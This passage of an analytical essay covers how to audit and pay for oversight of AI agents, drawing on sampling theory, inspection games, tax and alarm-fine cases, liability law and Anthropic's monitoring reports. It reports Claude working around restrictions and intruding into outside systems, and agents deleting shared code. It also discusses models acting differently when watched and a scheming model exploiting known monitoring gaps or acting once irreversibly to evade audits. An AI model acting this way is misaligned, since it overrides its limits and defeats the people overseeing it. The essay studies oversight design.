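Finally, a bound covers only the records the sample was drawn from. Anthropic first looked for intrusions like the PyPI one in about 141,000 transcripts of tests that might have had internet access. It found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts of tests that also had access. That set contained a fourth incident, which no sample of the original 141,000 could have found. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million (1.9%) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents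 and no others as serious. To learn how often the first scan was wrong, an auditor would have to sample at random from the roughly 472 million transcripts it set aside.

### Stratified sampling

The usual remedy is to divide the cases into groups, called strata, and sample every group at random but at different rates. Risky groups get more of the budget, and no group gets zero. Because the sampling rates are known, the auditor can still estimate the total:

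estimated dangerous actions = sum over groups of *N* × (*x* / *n*)

Here *N* is the number of actions in a group, *n* is the number audited, and *x* is the number of audited actions found dangerous. The invented company might divide a day's unflagged actions as follows.

| Group of unflagged actions | Actions | Audits | Share audited | What each find stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions | 800 | 200 | 25% | 4 |
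| Other actions scoring just below the threshold | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 10 |
| Everything else | 96,191 | 100 | 0.1% | About 960 |

After 30 days, the company would have audited 6,000 irreversible actions. If all were clean, it could conclude that fewer than 0.05% of such actions are dangerous, or about one every two and a half days. With 500 purely random audits a day, it would have audited only about 120 irreversible actions in that time and, if all were clean, could conclude only that fewer than 20 a day are dangerous. The trade-off is a very rough estimate for the largest group, where finding one dangerous action adds about 960 to that day's estimate.

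Survey statisticians usually sample each group in proportion to its size multiplied by how much its cases vary. If the company wants to estimate losses in dollars, a small group in which one mistake could cost $500,000 should therefore get far more audits than its size alone would justify.

Anthropic's monitoring of internal use in April 2026 had much the same form. One monitor read 25% of the exchanges in which common agent set-ups took actions, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of all traffic. It also read everything a second monitor flagged. Because an agent's run involves many exchanges, the monitor is more likely to read part of a run than these rates suggest. At 25%, it has a 94% chance of reading at least one exchange in a run with ten eligible exchanges, but at 0.2% the chance is only 33% even in a run of 200.

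People then read the 50 or so cases a week ranked most concerning. The second stage discards 95% of what the first stage flags. Anthropic tested it by inserting five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and it brought four of them to the researchers' attention. With only five cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%.

### The inspection game

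So far, the dangerous actions have been the same whatever the company audits. People may behave differently if they expect an audit. Suppose engineers at the invented company must test each new permission rule before giving it to an agent, and skipping the test saves an engineer $50 of time. If the penalty for skipping is worth $1,000 and the company audits a share *a* of the rules, skipping has an expected cost of $1,000 × *a*. An audit deters when

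probability of an audit × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Here, the company has to audit more than 5% of rules to deter skipped tests. An audit rate of 0.5% would deter them only if the penalty were more than 200 times the gain. If auditors notice only 80% of skipped tests, the company has to audit more than 6.25% of rules.

Game theorists call this an inspection game, because the company's best choice also depends on what the engineers do. Suppose an audit costs $20 and catching a skipped test is worth $1,000 to the company. Audits are worth the cost only if engineers skip more than 2% of tests. If nobody skips, the company will stop auditing, and once it stops, everyone has a reason to skip. In the only stable outcome, the company audits 5% of rules and engineers skip 2% of tests. Doubling the penalty would halve the audit rate but leave the skipping rate at 2%, because the skipping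 rate depends only on the company's costs and benefits.

The company can do better by committing to an audit rate in advance. If it announces that it will audit 6% of rules whatever it finds, an engineer who weighs the odds will stop skipping. The promise is hard to keep when audit after audit comes back clean and the budget looks wasted.

Dresher (1962) analysed a fixed-budget version of this problem in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. An inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover, and the other side can choose when to cheat. If the inspector uses up the budget early, the other side can cheat safely in the later periods, so the timing has to be unpredictable. The choice of cases has to be unpredictable too. Someone who knows how to keep a low score can evade an audit that checks only the highest-scoring actions, whereas a random audit could reach any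 action.

### Costly state verification

Two parties can also set terms other than audit rates and penalties. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked what contract they should sign when only one of them sees the outcome and the other must pay to check it. For example, a lender might fund a borrower whose business earns an uncertain amount. If repayments depended on reported earnings and the lender never checked, the borrower would always report a bad year. Checking every report would prevent this but waste money in good years.

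If the lender can't check at random, the best contract sets a fixed repayment. If the borrower pays it, the lender doesn't check. If the borrower reports being unable to pay, the lender checks, and the repayment depends on what the check finds. Lying gains the borrower nothing, because every unchecked report leads to the same payment and a false claim of hardship leads to a check. This contract resembles an ordinary loan with bankruptcy, so the cost of checking determines the form of the contract as well as the number of audits. Townsend also showed that checking a random selection of the claims of hardship can be cheaper than checking them all.

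The invented company could apply the same idea to an outside contractor that runs some of its agents, paying a flat fee for each batch of work and auditing only the batches for which the contractor claims extra costs. But a flat fee would tempt the contractor to skimp on safety, which the claims wouldn't reveal. Townsend's result also assumes that a check always uncovers the truth, and audits of agents often fail to do so.

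### A tax experiment in Denmark

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner and colleagues, 2011) describes a large experiment with the Danish tax authority that tested whether people respond to audit rates. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters to randomly chosen employees in both groups, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of an audit. A comparison group received no letter.

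Audited taxpayers reported more income the following year than those who weren't audited. Letters threatening an audit also raised reported income, and the effect was larger when the audit was certain than when there was a 50% chance of one. Both increases came from self-reported income. Neither audits nor letters noticeably changed the reporting of income that employers, banks or others had already reported to the authority. Evasion on that income was well under 1%, compared with roughly 40% on self-reported income.

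The experiment supports the inspection game, since people responded to the probability of an audit. It also suggests that independent records can matter more than audits. For the invented company, the closest equivalent is a permission-change log that engineers can't edit. The log would reveal a skipped test without an audit, much as an employer's report reveals undeclared wages.

### Whether audits deter AI systems

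Deterrence works only if the audited party knows that an audit is possible, cares about the penalty and can change its behaviour in response. Outside contractors and the engineers who configure agents meet these conditions. The case for deterring agents is much weaker. An agent that misreads an instruction isn't weighing a gain against a risk, so a higher audit rate won't make it read more carefully. Most of the behaviour in Anthropic's October report was what the company calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Claude never tried to hide what it had done in the four cybersecurity incidents, though a system worried about detection might have.

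When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that represents Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, though the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. This suggests the model behaves slightly better when it suspects a test. But observation can also make a model less candid. When questioned about the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

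Retraining is the nearest thing to a penalty for a model. It changes the model whether or not the model cares about the outcome, though perhaps not in the intended way. Anthropic points out that training penalises open misbehaviour, so any that survives is more likely to be careful or covert. Announcing the audit rules could have a similar effect. Publishing the audit rate may deter an engineer, but a scheming model could use a published list of unmonitored systems to decide where to act. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in the company's monitoring, and it omits the details from the public version of its assessment.

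Finding misbehavior is a better justification for auditing AI systems than deterring it. One finding can be enough to start a correction that covers every copy of the model, and a model that misbehaves will often do so more than once. Anthropic supports the second point with a calculation. If a model has *n* good opportunities to misbehave and takes each one independently with the same probability, its chance of misbehaving exactly once is highest when that probability is 1/*n*. Even then, the chance is only about 37% when *n* is large, and otherwise the model misbehaves either never or at least twice.

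Repetition makes an audit likely only if the audit rate is high enough. The invented company audits 25% of irreversible actions, so if a model took ten unflagged dangerous actions, all irreversible, there would be a 94% chance that at least one was audited. Under purely random audits at 0.5%, the chance would be about 5%. The calculation assumes that each decision is independent. A model that could coordinate its copies, or keep notes between sessions, could choose to act only once, and if that action were irreversible, an audit would come too late.

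## Who pays for each intervention

When a person checks an action at the invented company, the reviewer's time costs $2, and the waiting user loses ten minutes, worth $10. The company's accounts include the reviewer's wages but not the user's lost time or the harm to a customer whose records an agent deletes. The company could therefore choose an intervention rate that suits its own budget but leaves other people with larger losses.

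| Cost | Who bears it first | How it can move to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the checks | Whoever runs the monitor | The provider bills its customers for it |
| Delay and wrongful refusals | Users | Users turn the checks off, which exposes others to more harm |
| Attention and distress | Reviewers | The operator hires cheaper reviewers elsewhere |
| Missed harm | Users and third parties | A court or a contract makes the operator pay |
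| Blame | Whoever approved the action | The law holds the operator responsible instead |

A developer working alone on a private project bears nearly all of these costs and can weigh them against each other, but in a company they usually fall on different people.

### Billing for classifiers

Claude Code's auto mode sends part of the session's transcript and the proposed action to a second model, so each check uses tokens. At $2 per million tokens, the price of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a check that read 5,000 tokens would cost about one cent, as much as the invented company's stronger check. When auto mode launched in March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned customers that it might slightly increase token use, cost and delay.

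On 7 August, Anthropic stopped charging users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for these tokens. Enterprise customers, and those who used Claude through its API or a cloud provider, still paid until 19 September, when the classifier began running on the server by default for them too, at no charge, according to Anthropic's changelog. Customers still pay for the classifier's tokens if they choose the older version built into Claude Code. They also pay if their sessions fall back to it, but the software now warns them first.

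A further change on 6 November affected sessions with telemetry or feature flags off. If the server can't check an action in such a session, Claude Code now asks the user or denies the action instead of falling back to the built-in classifier. Customers can still choose that classifier, and the three big cloud platforms kept their existing arrangement. The customer avoids a charge for tokens, but the user may be interrupted an extra time.

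A provider that pays for every check has a reason to run fewer of them, but there is no sign so far that this has happened with auto mode. Four days after the September billing change, Anthropic extended the free server-side check to read-only and sandboxed shell commands.

OpenAI also absorbs the cost for many customers. Under its rate card, Auto-review is free for anyone signed in to Codex with a ChatGPT account, and the checks don't count towards usage limits. Code review, which looks for faults in finished code, is charged at the normal rate. People who use Codex with an API key pay for the tokens it uses, according to OpenAI's *Codex Pricing*, and that presumably includes the tokens used by Auto-review.

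Customers don't always know which rule applies to them. After Auto-review accounted for much of a month's 12,092 turns, one customer asked in the forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high* whether it counted as paid usage. Another user suggested going back to manual approval if the checks used too many tokens. For anyone signed in with ChatGPT, switching back would save no money and would bring back all the interruptions.

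GitHub, which hosts software projects, charges for each review by its Copilot assistant. Since 1 June 2026, it has billed these reviews in two parts, AI credits and minutes on the machines that run them (GitHub, 2026). According to GitHub's *How model pricing works*, the credits come from whoever requests the review, or from the code's author if a policy triggers it automatically. The minutes are charged to the project, and from there to the company. A developer who requests an optional review therefore uses credits for something that benefits the whole team, which could make people less willing to ask. An automatic policy removes that choice, but the author then pays for somebody else's decision.

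### Users' time and reviewers' conditions

Users bear the delays from checks and the harm from wrongful refusals. Even when the refusal rate is as low as 0.05%, as with Anthropic's misuse classifiers, the users whose requests are refused bear the whole burden. Fewer interruptions may let users finish more work. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more code changes, but more productive developers may have been more likely to adopt it.

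Software can limit the wait by refusing an action when nobody answers. In auto mode, Claude Code now waits two minutes for an answer before it denies certain dangerous deletion commands and tells the agent to rewrite them. A newer setting denies any action that would otherwise wait for a prompt. Both changes keep unattended work moving, but the agent may fail at a task because it was denied an action the user would have approved.

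Reviewing harmful content can cause distress as well as take time. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), Billy Perrigo of TIME investigated Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Workers told TIME that they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and all four who gave interviews described lasting psychological harm. Sama said that the workload was 70 passages a shift and that pay could reach $3.74 an hour.

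At 200 passages a shift and $2 an hour, a worker would earn nine cents per passage. An automated filter built this way still depends on people reading disturbing material, but they read it before the filter goes into use, so its operating costs don't include their work.

Conditions were also poor at some American contractors. Casey Newton's *The Trauma Floor* (2019), in The Verge, described Facebook moderators in Phoenix who earned $28,800 a year and had nine minutes of "wellness time" a day. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators in the United States who said the work had damaged their mental health.

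These cases are a guide to working conditions for people who review misuse, such as requests for abusive material. Someone who approves shell commands all day is more likely to be bored than traumatised. In both jobs, the work can burden reviewers more than their hourly wage reflects.

### Missed harm and blame

When an oversight mechanism misses a dangerous action, the victim may have had no say in how often the mechanism intervened. Anthropic's internal incident log includes cases of agents deleting shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and trying to alter the structure of a live database. In one case, auto mode stopped deletions Claude had queued that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Whoever was running those jobs would have borne the loss.

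Blame often falls on the person closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases was the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes the argument that the main causes lay in the interaction between pilots and automation, which no certification process covered. The autopilot hadn't malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, so only the pilots were left to blame.

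The death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in Arizona in 2018, shows how a system's intervention rate can contribute to a fatal crash. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before reacting to a hazard because it worried about false alarms. The safety driver was supposed to take over but was watching a video on a phone. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing factor. Prosecutors did not charge Uber but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

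The driver was inattentive and bears some of the blame, but Uber had set the delay, hired the driver and decided how closely to supervise the job.

People may also hold a person more responsible when an AI system shares the work. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found this effect when a person and an AI were jointly responsible. Earlier research found that people readily blame algorithms for errors, sometimes more than they blame humans for the same error, so the effect probably depends on how the person and the AI share the work.

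At the invented company, if reviewers read all 1,009 flags and stop 80% of the dangerous actions among them, about 2.8 dangerous actions still go through each day. Reviewers approved 1.8 of these, and the monitor missed the other one. If the reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6%, 8.8 would go through, and reviewers would have approved 7.8 of them. The company could then blame a named employee for most of its failures, even though it had given that employee a task that people do badly.

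*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which examines teams of people and drones, warns that requiring human approval creates a moral crumple zone when the approval becomes a rubber stamp. It recommends that people control the mission's purpose, boundaries and morally significant classifications rather than every drone movement. People would then make fewer decisions, but they can also set boundaries badly. In Yan's experiment, participants who wrote rules for an assistant beforehand blocked less of its overreach than those who decided on each action.

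### Whose costs count

Suppose the invented company's reviewers stop 80% of the dangerous actions they see, whether they read all 1,009 flags or only the 58 that a stronger model also flags. The best arrangement then depends on which costs the company counts.

| Invented company, one day | No oversight | People read all flags | Stronger check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $0 | $10 | $20 |
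| Reviewers' time | $0 | $2,018 | $116 |
| Harm that still occurs | $50,000 | $14,000 | $17,600 |
| Total without users' delay | $50,000 | about $16,000 | about $17,700 |
| Users' delay | $0 | $10,090 | $581 |
| Total of all costs | $50,000 | about $26,100 | about $18,300 |

A company that pays for harm but ignores its users' time would send every flag to a person, which saves it about $1,700 a day compared with the stronger check. Its users would lose about $9,500 more a day in waiting time, so the stronger check is cheaper overall by about $7,800 a day.

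A company that bears neither the harm nor the delay would choose no oversight. It would save between $136 and about $2,000 a day and leave $50,000 of harm to others. Outsiders who bear the harm but not the delay would want every action reviewed, which would cut the harm to $10,000 but cost the company and its users $1.2 million.

If the company ignores delay, the stronger check is worth its cost to the company once it bears more than about 0.4% of the harm. Above about 53%, the company would rather have people read every flag. A modest amount of liability could therefore get it to install a monitor, while much heavier liability could push it towards human review of every flag, which wastes its users' time.

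Cheap labour has the same effect. At $12.50 an hour, the rate that OpenAI paid Sama, a two-minute review would cost 42 cents instead of $2. If the company bore more than about 11% of the harm, it would then prefer to have people read every flag. Reviewers would read 17 times as many cases, and this would appear as good value in the company's accounts.

These comparisons also depend on reviewers being equally accurate under both arrangements. If a shorter queue raised their catch rate from 80% to 85%, the stronger check would be cheaper even for a company that ignored delay. Better working conditions for reviewers could settle the disagreement between the company and its users.

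### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. The division applies only to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so it doesn't cover most coding agents.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to interpret its output, override it and stop it. Those people should also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify ones for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

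In practice, the provider pays for the controls and the deployer pays for the people who use them, so the provider has a financial reason to specify human review instead of building a better monitor. The requirement for effective oversight limits this, but the Act sets no maximum number of cases per reviewer and no minimum share of errors a reviewer must catch.

The Act does set the intervention rate for one use, at 100%. When a high-risk system identifies a person remotely from biometric data, such as a face on camera, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have each verified it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum work where they consider this requirement disproportionate. The Act leaves the quality of each review to the deployer.

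These duties were due to apply to uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Until then, contracts and existing law will mostly determine who pays for oversight in these areas.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) criticises the Act's related requirement that providers help deployers interpret a system's output. The paper argues that an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is constructed afterwards and is a poor basis for accountability. It recommends relying instead on records that the surrounding software makes as the agent acts. Such records would help a reviewer accused of carelessness, because they could show what the prompt contained and how many prompts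 came before it.

### Negligence and strict liability

Courts can make an operator pay for harm after it happens. Under a negligence rule, the operator pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand gave a test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. Under his test, an owner is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. The escalation rule is the same test, adjusted for how often a review works.

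By this test, the invented company would be negligent if it did not review a high-scoring flag, because a $12 review prevents $240 of harm on average. Skipping a low-scoring flag would not be negligent, since the same review prevents an average of only $5.64. One dangerous action a day is among the low-scoring flags, and its victim would bear the $5,000 loss.

Strict liability makes the operator pay even if it took reasonable care. In this example, the company would review the same number of flags, still skipping low-scoring ones during the day, but it would have to compensate the victim for the remaining harm. Strict liability could still reduce harm in other ways, such as by discouraging the company from running so many agents. The victim also wouldn't have to prove what the company's monitor should have caught.

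*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* recommends strict liability so that firms can't use an agent's apparent autonomy as an excuse. It would place responsibility on the people who configure the agent. That could create another moral crumple zone, because the person who configures a coding agent is often an ordinary developer who added a permission rule to stop the prompts. Holding the company liable would avoid this, as long as the company couldn't pass the loss on to that developer.

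A revised EU directive on product liability comes close to strict liability for software, because it makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of negligence. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only individuals, and it excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes. If an agent deleted a business's customer database, the business would have to rely on its contract or on other law.

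### Fines for false burglar alarms

Police forces faced a similar problem with burglar alarms long before AI agents. Alarm owners and security companies benefited from a quick response, but the police paid for every false alarm. *False Burglar Alarms*, Rana Sampson's guide for the US Department of Justice, reported that American police answered about 36 million alarm activations in 2002, at a cost of about $1.8 billion, and that between 94% and 98% of them were false.

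Many cities responded by requiring owners to register their alarms and fining them for repeated false alarms, often after a few free ones each year. Montgomery County, Maryland, combined registration with rising fees, and police responses fell substantially even as the number of alarms grew. The fines gave owners a reason to repair faulty sensors and learn to use their systems.

The share of alarms that are false is a poor measure of whether fines work. If 98 of every 100 alarms are false and a fine halves that number, 49 of the remaining 51 (96%) are still false. Police time falls by almost half, but the percentage hardly changes. A company that charges its teams for false flags should track flags per agent as well as precision.

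Salt Lake City went further in 2000, when its police stopped answering ordinary burglar alarms until someone, usually a private guard, had verified them at the scene. Police responses to alarms fell by about 90%. Alarm owners and security companies took on part of the cost because they had to pay for the guards. The policy works like a cascade in which the guard is the cheaper first check, but a real burglar gains the time the guard takes to arrive.

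Sandy Springs, Georgia, fined alarm companies instead of their customers for false alarms. The industry sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for the city in 2020. Alarm companies install the systems and pass the alarms on to the police, so they can often do more than a customer to prevent false ones. By the same reasoning, the invented company should charge the team that maintains the monitor for its false flags, not the developers whose harmless actions it stopped.

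### The British Fee for Intervention

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, charges a business for an inspector's time only if the inspector finds a material breach of the law, meaning one serious enough to require written notice. The scheme, called Fee for Intervention, began in October 2012 at £124 an hour, and the rate has risen since.

The scheme moved part of the cost of enforcement from taxpayers to businesses that break the rules. It may also encourage businesses to fix problems before an inspection, but that effect is hard to separate from the effects of the threat of prosecution and other changes in workplace safety.

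Two reviews in 2014 came to different conclusions about how the Fee for Intervention scheme affected the Health and Safety Executive. Martin Temple's review warned that linking the regulator's income to the breaches it found could damage its reputation for impartiality. Temple recommended phasing the scheme out unless the government could break that link or show that the benefits outweighed the damage. A panel chaired by Alan Harding examined the scheme's first 18 months and found no evidence that it had influenced enforcement decisions. The panel saw no workable alternative that would recover the costs.

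The regulator also controlled the process for disputing its own invoices. After a legal challenge by the services company OCS, it set up an independent panel in 2017 to decide disputes. A company that charges for interventions on agents needs a similar separation, because a review team that keeps the fees would gain from calling borderline actions dangerous.

A fee charged only for justified interventions can also be very high when most interventions are false alarms. Each day at the invented company, human reviewers who read every flag stop 7.2 dangerous actions, and the checks, reviews and delays cost about $12,100. To recover all of that, the company would have to charge the responsible teams about $1,700 per dangerous action stopped. If the stronger check ran first, the fee would be about $110. The British scheme avoids such high fees by charging only for time spent on the breach, so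 taxpayers fund the inspections that find nothing.

### When charges discourage alarms

Charging for each intervention can also stop people from asking for help. Desmond and Valdez (2013), in *Unpolicing the Urban Poor*, studied a rule in Milwaukee that let the city charge landlords for repeated police calls to their properties. Nearly a third of the citations resulted from domestic violence. Most landlords who received a domestic violence citation evicted the tenant or threatened to. The rule gave victims a strong reason not to call the police.

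The incentive at a company is milder but works in the same way. Anthropic's tools let an administrator show teams marked-up prices for Claude, up to ten times the normal rate, so that the company can charge them internally. If the invented company charged a team $12 for each review its agent requested, the team would save money by configuring the agent to request fewer. On average, each flagged action that went unreviewed would save the company $12 but cost it $36 in harm that a review would have prevented.

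Charging the team for harm as well would restore the balance in theory. But a $5,000 loss is rare and may go undiscovered for months, while the $12 charges arrive every day. The team may also hide mistakes to avoid the larger charge.

Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to a system run by NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Pilots gain some protection by reporting, and the regulator learns about dangers it might otherwise miss.

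The invented company could pay for reviews from a central budget and never charge a person or team for raising a concern. It could charge only for false alarms with a known cause that somebody has failed to fix. Suppose the monitor misjudges one type of file and raises ten false flags a day. The resulting reviews and delays cost $120 a day, and the company could start charging that to the monitor's maintainers a week after the first report.
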